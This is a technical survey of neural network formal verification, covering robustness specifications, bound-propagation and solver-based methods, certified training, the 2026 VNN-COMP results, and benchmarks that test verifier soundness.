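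Even defining the set of images that a camera can produce would help, since most combinations of pixel values are noise. Cordeiro and colleagues write that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition either. Researchers therefore use substitutes.

### What the substitutes leave out

The most common substitute for a full specification is local robustness around human-labelled images. If a photograph shows a stop sign, every image that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel should also count as a stop sign. Stating this requirement takes only a photograph and a label, not a definition of a stop sign.

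However, pixel distance poorly matches what people regard as similar. If the camera moves sideways by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a black letter may change from black to white, the largest change possible. The shifted image lies far outside the set, although it looks the same. Yet the set contains countless patterns of faint noise that no camera would produce.

Geng and colleagues found that the sets are also too small to cover new images. A new image of a handwritten 1 can be much further from the nearest training image than that training image is from the closest image the network misclassifies. A provable set must stop short of the misclassified image, so it cannot reach the new one. The sets around the MNIST training images covered 0% of the test images, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls the method "simple but extremely overfitted".

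Geng and colleagues instead proposed defining $X$ by a pattern of active and inactive neurons in the network. Images of the same digit tend to share such a pattern, and $X$ contains every input that produces it. The patterns they could verify covered up to 84% of the test images. But the patterns come from the network being verified, so they don't provide an independent definition of a digit. One pattern for the digit 0 matched 775 of the 980 zeros in the test set, but also one image of another digit. Proving that the network answers 0 for every input with this pattern would therefore also prove that it misclassifies that image.

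Camera motion is a more realistic change. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, contains networks that sort indoor objects into 20 classes. Its designers start from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room and calculate what the camera would see as it moves along one axis or rotates about another. They record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the motion, and these ranges define $X$. A proof then covers every camera position along that motion.

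The motions are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 0.00001 metres in ten microseconds. The scan also covers a fixed scene, with no people walking through and no changes in lighting. Because the designers treat each pixel separately, $X$ includes combinations of pixel values that occur at no camera position. Proofs remain valid, but counterexamples can be images the camera would never see.

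Other benchmarks use a second neural network to generate the images. A verifier can then check a classifier on every image the generator produces from a range of settings, such as how slanted a digit is. This allows checking changes that nobody could describe pixel by pixel, but the proof covers only the generator's images, and someone still has to show that they include what a real camera records.

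The last substitute is to state the requirement for the whole system, without mentioning images. For example, the car in the crosswind must never leave the road. But a proof then needs some description of the perception network's mistakes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the network with a table of probabilities. When the car is one metre left of the centre, for instance, the table might give a 95% chance of the answer "left" and a 5% chance of "centre". Existing tools can then calculate how likely the whole system is to fail.

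This approach leaves out the network itself. If engineers estimate the table from recorded data, it may be too favourable, and *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that a verifier may then approve an unsafe system. Mistakes also come in runs. Ten misses in a row would be practically impossible for a network that misses 1% of pedestrians if its errors were independent from image to image. But if the network misses people in dark coats, it may miss the same person ten times, and the table will not show this unless its states include coat colour.

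### An attempt with a small robot car

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues tried to take a perception network from data collection to formal verification. Their group at Maynooth University in Ireland built a track from Lego road plates and used a small robot car fitted with a camera. For each image, the network had to output the two coordinates of the centre of the path, which the car would use to calculate its motor commands.

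They took 385 photographs and labelled them by hand. To make verification easier, they reduced the images to 112 by 112 pixels in greyscale and limited the network to about 234,000 weights. They trained two versions, one normally and one with an added penalty whenever a small change to an image changed the output too much.

The specification was local robustness, in the form given above. Even if verification had fully succeeded, it would have shown only that the network's answer stays nearly the same for images close to particular photographs, not that the answer lies on the path.

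They did not get that far. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which had won recent competitions, needed modification because it was designed for networks that output classes rather than coordinates. They managed to install four other verifiers through a common interface. Two could not process the network, one stopped with an error, and the fourth returned "unknown".

Another tool, NNV, did calculate limits on the output. Pixel values were scaled to a small fixed range, and when each could change by at most 0.001, the limits on the horizontal coordinate for one photograph were 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. With changes of up to 0.01, the limits spanned the entire image. The network trained with the penalty had satisfied the constraint far more often in tests, but its limits were no tighter (8 and 107 for the smaller change).

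Bukhari and colleagues concluded that the network is sensitive to changes in its input. The wide limits alone do not establish this, because a loose calculation can also produce them, as it did for the earlier two-line program.

Some of the obstacles were software problems, such as outdated dependencies and unsupported layer types, and these have become less serious. By 2026, α,β-CROWN supported the layers that had caused trouble, and the competition included networks that estimate quantities rather than classes. Choosing $X$ is still difficult. Bukhari and colleagues wrote that properties usually apply only around images one already has, which leaves no real guarantee for unseen data.

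### Does robustness around sampled images matter for safety?

One could conclude that these robustness proofs are nearly worthless for safety. They cover almost none of the images a car will encounter, the image changes they allow for may never occur, and a perfectly robust network can still give wrong answers. Dolcetti and colleagues add that researchers mostly verify models rather than systems, although a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe.

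Engineers can still use these proofs to make statistical estimates that testing alone cannot give. Ladner and colleagues report on a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. It classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of all the test images, a verifier also proved that no change of up to 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale would alter the correct answer. If the test images are a fair sample, about two thirds of new images from the same source will also have this property, even though none of them lies inside a verified set.

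The figure is still only a statistic, and a poor one for a car. In a network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, it fell to 35.5% for such changes. It also depends on the sample, so a figure measured on sunny photographs gives no information about fog.

Robustness is more useful when the output is a measurement. Suppose that Bukhari and colleagues had proved that small changes around a photograph move the estimated centre by at most 5 pixels, and that the estimate for the photograph itself was off by 3 pixels. The error would then be at most 8 pixels for every image within those changes. The crosswind proof requires this kind of limit on its sensor error, but for every image on the drive, and 385 photographs with a thin margin around each do not cover all of those images.

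## Proving a property of a single network

How verifiers prove a specification is easiest to follow on a network small enough to calculate by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \max(0, z_1) + \max(0, z_2)$$

The specification is that $y$ never exceeds 2.5. This holds because the largest possible output is 2, but a verifier still has to prove it.

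### Intervals, lines and cases

The method that needs the least computation calculates with ranges, as one verifier did for the earlier two-line program. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a number from 0 to 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. The limit of 4 is valid but useless here. No input reaches it, because $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$, while $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

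A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. Between −2 and 2, the line $z/2 + 1$ meets the ReLU at both ends and lies above it in between, so

$$y \;\le\; \left(\tfrac{z_1}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\tfrac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

Now $x_2$ cancels, as it should. But the line is one unit too high at $z = 0$, and a limit of 3 does not prove that $y$ stays below 2.5.

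Splitting into cases removes the remaining error. If the sign of $z$ is known, the ReLU is itself a straight line, either $z$ or 0:

| Sign of $z_1$ | Sign of $z_2$ | Output $y$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive or 0 | positive or 0 | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| positive or 0 | negative or 0 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| negative or 0 | positive or 0 | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| negative or 0 | negative or 0 | 0 | 0 |

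Every input belongs to at least one row, so $y$ never exceeds 2 and the proof is finished. However, the number of rows doubles with every ReLU. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which makes about $2 \times 10^{90}$ rows.

### Handing the problem to a solver

One way to organise the cases is to translate the network into constraints for an existing kind of solver. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) looks for numbers that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic statements. For the example, an engineer gives it the ranges of the inputs, the two sums, the violation $y > 2.5$, and for each ReLU with output $a$ the statement

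$$(z \ge 0 \text{ and } a = z) \quad \text{or} \quad (z \le 0 \text{ and } a = 0)$$

The solver chooses one side of each "or" and checks whether the remaining linear constraints have a solution. A solution is a counterexample to the specification. If no combination of choices has a solution, the specification holds.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues used on ACAS Xu in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to violate the ReLU function, fixes these violations one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when repeated fixes to the same ReLU fail. This avoided many splits, but some properties still took days to check.

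SMT solvers can also learn from contradictions. In the example, $z_2 \le 0$ makes the second ReLU output 0, and the first outputs at most 2, so no violation is possible whatever the sign of $z_1$. A solver that records this doesn't have to try $z_2 \le 0$ again. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, combines this kind of learning with faster ways of calculating limits.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) expresses the cases with a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the constraints for one ReLU are

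$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,\delta, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

With $\delta = 1$ the constraints force $a = z$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $a = 0$. To maximise $y$, the solver first lets each $\delta$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. For the example this gives a maximum of 3, reached at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ with both $\delta$s at 0.75 and both ReLU outputs at 1.5. The actual ReLU outputs at that input are both 1, so the solver has to fix one $\delta$ at 0 and then at 1, solving again each time.

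These encodings are exact, but general-purpose solvers are slow on large networks. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) tightened limits with both the commercial solver Gurobi and their own procedure for graphics processors (GPUs). Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when cut off after ten steps, while their procedure took 0.0028 seconds for similar accuracy.

### Propagating linear limits

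Most leading verifiers therefore rely on bound propagation, which passes limits through the layers by arithmetic alone. The general rule for a ReLU whose input lies between $l$ and $u$ is

$$
\begin{cases}
\max(0,z) = 0 & \text{if } u \le 0\\[2pt]
\max(0,z) = z & \text{if } l \ge 0\\[2pt]
\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \dfrac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} & \text{otherwise, for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1}
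\end{cases}
$$

A ReLU is stable if its input cannot change sign. Stable ReLUs introduce no error, so only unstable ones loosen the limits. With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper line is $z/2 + 1$, as in the example.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies the rule backwards. It begins with an expression for the output, replaces each ReLU in it with a line, and continues layer by layer until only the inputs are left. At each ReLU the sign of its coefficient determines which line to use. An upper limit needs the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The result is a linear expression $A x + c$. If the inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of a central point $\hat{x}$, its largest value is

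$$A\hat{x} + |A|\,\varepsilon + c$$

where $|A|$ is the sum of the coefficients without their signs. For the example, $A = (1, 0)$, $c = 2$, $\hat{x} = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, which gives 3 again.

In a deeper network, the verifier first needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden ReLU, and each pair requires its own backward calculation. Loose limits in an early layer also make the lines in every later layer looser.

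The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is free, and a good choice can help considerably. Suppose the next layer multiplies $y$ by a negative weight, so that a lower limit on $y$ matters. With the same slope for both ReLUs,

$$y \;\ge\; \alpha z_1 + \alpha z_2 \;=\; 2\alpha x_1 \;\ge\; -2\alpha$$

A slope of 1 gives −2, and a slope of 0 gives the exact minimum, 0. In a large network, the best slopes differ between ReLUs. α-CROWN improves them in small steps, much as training improves weights. Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, stopping early leaves the limit less precise but still sound.

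Other tools work forwards through the network and keep a set of possible values at each layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the version that uses zonotopes, which are sets made by adding a centre and several line segments. The tool computes the effect of a linear layer on a zonotope exactly, but approximates a ReLU with a line plus an error term. In the example, each ReLU output is $z/2 + 1/2$ with an error of at most $1/2$, so $y$ is $x_1 + 1$ with an error of at most 1, and the limit is again 3.

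### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines cheap limits with case splitting. The verifier calculates a limit for the whole problem, and if that is not enough, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each part. The example starts with a limit of 3. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of $z_1$:

- If $z_1 \le 0$, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 2. This case needs no further splitting.
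- If $z_1 \ge 0$, the first ReLU equals $z_1$, but the second is still unstable, and the limit is $\tfrac{3}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + 1 \le 3$. The verifier splits on $z_2$ and gets $2x_1$ or $x_1 + x_2$, neither of which exceeds 2.

The proof now needs three cases rather than four. The reduction is much larger in large networks, because a single successful limit can remove the need to check all the sign combinations below it.

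The verifier should also use the sign condition. In the case $z_1 \ge 0$, adding $\beta z_1$ with $\beta \ge 0$ cannot decrease the output $y$, so any upper limit on $y + \beta z_1$ is also an upper limit on $y$. β-CROWN searches for the values of $\beta$ that make this limit lowest. α,β-CROWN is named after its two kinds of adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

A verifier can split the inputs instead. Dividing the range of $x_1$ at 0 and 0.5 gives three boxes with limits of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which also proves the property. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but poorly for an image with thousands of pixels, where halving the range of one pixel changes very little.

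Zhou and colleagues found a way to avoid some splits altogether. The first calculation showed that $y \le x_1 + 2$, so a counterexample with $y > 2.5$ would need $x_1 > 0.5$. The verifier can discard the rest of the box. In what remains, $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes $0.8z + 0.4$, and

$$y \;\le\; 1.6x_1 + 0.8 \;\le\; 2.4$$

That completes the proof without any splits. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, this technique and a more precise variant reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. Recalculating limits on a smaller box is also fast. For one network with three hidden layers, it took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full new propagation could take 10 seconds.

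Cutting planes are extra inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but that exclude some of the false solutions. The false solution in the example had both ReLU outputs at 1.5 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The constraints on each ReLU separately allow this value, because 1.5 lies exactly on the upper line, so no choice of slopes can push the limit below 3. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call this limitation of single-neuron methods the convex relaxation barrier.

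An inequality about both ReLUs together gets past it. The output $y$ is a convex function of the inputs, so the difference between $y$ and a linear function is largest at a corner of the square. At all four corners, $y$ equals $x_1 + 1$. It follows that

$$\max(0, z_1) + \max(0, z_2) \;\le\; x_1 + 1 \;\le\; 2$$

for every input, and this proves the property at once. Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons in a large network would take too long. Shmuel and Katz select a few neurons with the rules that verifiers already use to decide where to split. On local robustness queries for networks that classify handwritten digits, the addition let the Marabou verifier solve 49% more queries and reduced its running time by 17%.

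Before or alongside these steps, most verifiers look for counterexamples by following the slope of the output from a few starting points. If the specification had been $y \le 1.9$, increasing $x_1$ from any point where both sums are positive would soon have led to a counterexample.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and running a network once is enough to check a counterexample. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for all of them.

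A translation from logic to networks shows why. In the problem 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, for instance "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$". Write true as 1 and false as 0. This clause fails only if $p = 0$, $q = 0$ and $r = 1$, and

$$\max(0,\; r - p - q)$$

is 1 in exactly that situation and 0 otherwise. One ReLU per clause can therefore count the failures. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, add two ReLUs for each variable $p$:

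$$\max(0, p) - \max(0, 2p - 1)$$

This expression is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and positive when $p$ is in between. The network therefore has an input that fails no clauses and contains only 0s and 1s exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Any complete verifier could thus solve 3-SAT. If P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe, no complete verifier can be fast on every network.

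This is a statement about the worst case, not a forecast for a particular network. The annual verifier competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools solved all of them. Ladner and colleagues also report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties within a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement since 2017, but it could not alone have made a search through $10^{90}$ cases feasible.

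How many ReLUs are unstable matters more than what the network computes. For any constant $c$,

$$z = c + \max(0, z - c) - \max(0, c - z)$$

so one can replace a stable ReLU with two unstable ones without changing a single output. A benchmark called Relusplitter does this kind of thing deliberately, by turning networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. PyRAT, the verifier of the French research institute CEA-List, solved 94 of its 120 problems, and the two leading tools solved all of them.

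### Training networks that are easier to verify

If difficulty depends on the weights, training can reduce it. Certified training calculates, for each example, a guaranteed limit on the error over a whole set of nearby inputs and changes the weights to lower this limit. One popular method, MTL-IBP, mixes two quantities:

$$L = (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the weights of two estimates of the worst-case error. One is the error on the worst nearby input that a quick search finds, which may be too low. The other is an upper limit computed from interval bounds, which may be far too high.

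Such training can reduce accuracy, as the small network shows. If training lowered its interval limit of 4 by removing $x_2$ from both sums, the network would compute $2\max(0, x_1)$. Intervals would then be enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2, but the output at $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ would change from 1 to 0.

In theory, this loss is avoidable. Albarghouthi describes results that extend the universal approximation theorem to verification: a function can always be approximated closely by a network for which interval bounds are nearly exact. However, the known construction is of little practical help because the network's size is likely to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

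Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University measured the standard and certified accuracy of six image classifiers for the 2026 competition, including the two mentioned earlier for small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset). TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes, and CNN-7 is a network with seven layers. Standard accuracy is the share of images a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proved that no allowed change to the image alters the answer. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 images for each network.

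| Images, largest change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

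Ordinary networks routinely exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above even the best standard accuracy in the table. Training for changes of 8/255 lowers accuracy far more than training for changes of 2/255.

For the first, narrower network, certified accuracy is 17.5 percentage points below standard accuracy. Timeouts account for 6.6 points, and the other 10.9 are images for which an allowed change produces a wrong answer. Widening the network hardly changes the share of such images (10.8%) but more than doubles the timeouts. The wide network's lower certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it is less robust. If all the unfinished checks had ended in proofs, its certified accuracy would have been 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower network.

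Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. These alone would take almost 35 days if run one after another. Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, since a more robust network is of limited practical use if nobody can verify its robustness in reasonable time.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP began in 2020 and is the best available comparison of verifiers. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the organisers presented the results on 24 July. Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, which are sets of networks and properties with time limits. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 properties.

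The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Teams could choose 64 virtual processors without a GPU, or fewer processors with a choice of two GPUs. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with an Nvidia A10G GPU, which has 24 gigabytes of memory.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150. Speed within the time limit does not affect the score. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 and the others receive a proportionate score, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

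| Tool | Developed at | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple (9th place) | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

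α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the properties. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples along the slope and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without any branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Branch and bound thus matters mainly for proofs. The benchmarks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the designers of several image benchmarks removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove.

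Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had an AI system, Claude Code, write the new verifier Vibecheck over two months, mostly using Opus 4.8. The program combines most of the methods described above, from zonotopes and MILP to optimised slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. It scored 97% as many points as α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research by several groups, and received no penalties for wrong answers. Bak helps organise the competition and knows its benchmarks well, but the rules and machines were the same for everyone. The result suggests that good engineering of published methods is no longer scarce. It also makes independent checks of verifiers more important, because people may not have read all the code that produces a proof.

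A tool can receive the full score of 100 on a benchmark and still leave problems unsolved. α,β-CROWN received 100 on Kaulen's certified-training problems after settling 38 of 60. It also received 100 on a traffic-sign benchmark, where it found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, though no tool proved any of them. The traffic-sign networks round intermediate values to −1 or 1, which makes them small and energy-efficient, but a tiny change in the input can flip many values at once.

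In the second track, all 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu turned out to be false, and four tools found a counterexample for each.

### Network size and transformers

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on several benchmarks from the main track:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
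| Remaining life of aircraft equipment | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is a network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Proving anything about a network with 138 million weights is an achievement, but the 18 properties range from allowing one pixel to change to allowing all of them to change, and the easiest ones leave most of the network's values almost fixed. The transformers were much harder to verify, even though they have less than a thousandth as many weights.

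Transformers are the architecture behind language models and many recent vision systems. In their attention step, they multiply numbers that both depend on the input and then apply the softmax function, which turns a list of scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ into weights

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \cdots}$$

Both operations are still nonlinear when the sign of every score is known, so splitting by sign, which finishes a proof for ReLUs, leaves a curved function to approximate. Each weight also depends on all the scores, and errors in the scores' limits add up. α,β-CROWN can split the range of a curved function into pieces and bound each piece with tighter lines. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) proposes a way to calculate exact limits for the softmax step.

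The competition uses transformers simplified to make proofs possible. They have two or three layers, use a kind of normalisation that is easier to verify than the standard one, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all properties with known counterexamples, so the benchmark can hardly expose a false proof.

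Some developers extend their tools to other kinds of network instead. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of NNV that covers networks for video, three-dimensional medical scans and graphs such as power grids, but not transformers. NNV represents possible values as star sets, which are like zonotopes with extra linear constraints. These constraints let NNV treat unstable ReLUs exactly by splitting a set in two.

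Tumlin and colleagues can also account for changes in the weights, such as those that occur when engineers round them to fit a small onboard computer. For changes comparable to 8-bit rounding in one layer of a digit classifier, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images keep their correct class, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Where exact analysis would take too long, NNV3 can run the network on samples instead. This probabilistic mode works for any architecture, but it only guarantees that the calculated limits hold with a stated probability for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples, which an attacker's inputs need not be.

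Researchers have also started trying to verify language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to show that small changes to the internal numbers that represent a text do not alter the predicted next word. The largest model it covers is GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and has 124 million weights in its smallest version. The calculated limits were not reliable by themselves, so the method multiplies them by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 still allowed some false certificates. A factor of 2 produced none in 450 checks, but the share of certified GPT-2 predictions at the largest reported change fell from 54% to 40%. A factor chosen by checking samples does not give a proof. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, whose title presents it as a step towards verifying large GPT models with a new kind of set.

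Memory is another obstacle. A backward calculation stores a coefficient for each pair of neuron and input. For a layer of 10,000 neurons and the 150,528 inputs of VGG-16, that is 1.5 billion coefficients, which take up 6 gigabytes if the program stores them all. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard programs must hold all of this data on a single GPU, and they adapt methods from the training of large models to spread it over several.

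Verifiers are therefore closer to handling deployed networks for some tasks than for others. Collins proposed the equipment-life networks as a realistic case for future avionics, and seven tools settled every property. For object detection, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of a network based on the widely used detector YOLOv2, but the designers had replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. Language models in current use have billions of weights or more. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that verifiers will eventually prove individual properties of such models, but reports that SMT solvers and the methods that propagate sets still apply only to small networks.

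## Solver errors, rounding and attackers

A verifier can report a property as proved although the deployed network violates it. The verifier may have a bug, or the chip may round numbers that the proof treats as exact. Even a property that holds gives no guarantee for inputs outside the set $X$ that the specification covers. An attacker looking for rare failures has good reason to start with these gaps, because engineers may have stopped testing there once they had a proof.

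### Bugs in verifiers

A program that implements a sound method can still contain errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. No participating tool found a counterexample in that benchmark, so the scores did not reveal the errors.

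This is a general weakness of the competition, since the organisers usually don't know the correct answers. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample, and if it is valid, the proof was false. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues list the following errors for the main track in 2026:

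| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. The counts combine wrong answers with violations that a tool reported without a counterexample, so they don't show how many proofs were false.

Agate, an early prototype built by David Shriver alone, produced invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug in its output code. Such a bug does not make an unsafe network look safe, but on the ACAS Xu benchmark, which has 47 violated properties, Agate received 46 penalties and no credit for any counterexample.

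SobolBox made only two errors, but in both it probably reported a violated property as proved, which is the dangerous kind of error. It runs the network on many inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if these stay within the limits. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". On one benchmark of 21 properties, the two leading tools each found 12 counterexamples. SobolBox found 10 and received two penalties, presumably for the other two.

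α,β-CROWN made one recorded error and gave 3,164 correct answers. That is a good record for complex software, but it includes only errors that someone caught.

### Planting counterexamples

Building problems whose answers are known beforehand can catch more errors. For the competition's 3-SAT networks, the designer generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. But a verifier can handle these small artificial networks correctly and still have a bug in its code for convolutions.

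Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained image classifiers with hidden counterexamples. For half of the images in a dataset, they chose a random change within the allowed limits and a random wrong class. They then trained the network with two aims:

- At each planted point, the wrong class should win, but only by a small margin. A large margin would make the point easier to find.
- Everywhere else near the images, the network should resist the usual search for counterexamples, which follows the slope of the output.

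The aims conflict because making the network robust around an image tends to erase the planted error. Training against newly found attacks also undid progress against earlier ones, so the network was trained against all the attacks from several recent rounds. Planted points were discarded if they had not become counterexamples or if a stronger search could find them.

The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier's preliminary search should miss them, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports for a property with a hidden counterexample is false. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version of the benchmark for the competition.

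The other half of the images have no planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. The competition dropped this safeguard for a time, and every property in the 2025 version had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). A developer who read this could have avoided all penalties without fixing the bug, by never reporting a proof on the benchmark.

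### Networks that are robust by construction

Hidden counterexamples test for false proofs. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) instead builds problems in which the property is true for a mathematical reason that may be hard for a verifier to use.

A small version of one construction takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and computes

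$$z_1 = 0.1 + x, \qquad z_2 = 0.1 - x, \qquad y = \max(0, z_1, z_2)$$

The sum $z_1 + z_2$ is always 0.2, so the larger of the two is at least 0.1, and so is $y$. But each ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so a verifier that treats them as independent has to allow for both being negative, which would make $y$ zero. The actual problems use up to 128 such pairs and 100 inputs. PyRAT proved all 14, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6, Marabou 2 and nnenum none.

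Another construction begins with a layer that maps every allowed input to the same point. The output of the remaining layers is then constant, so the rest of the network can be any size. A third construction uses an exact solver to calculate the distance $r$ to the nearest counterexample, then sets the robustness radius to be verified at, for example, $0.999r$.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 problems, with a limit of 600 seconds each:

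| Verifier | Proofs | False counterexamples | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Only 8 of the 1,125 runs gave a wrong answer, and Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances, for example on the problems with a distance of $0.999r$. The title's "provably robust" is slightly too strong, because for the 22 problems with polynomial networks they only searched for a violation from 50 random starting points and kept the problem if they found none. The distances $r$ also come from a solver that calculates with rounded numbers.

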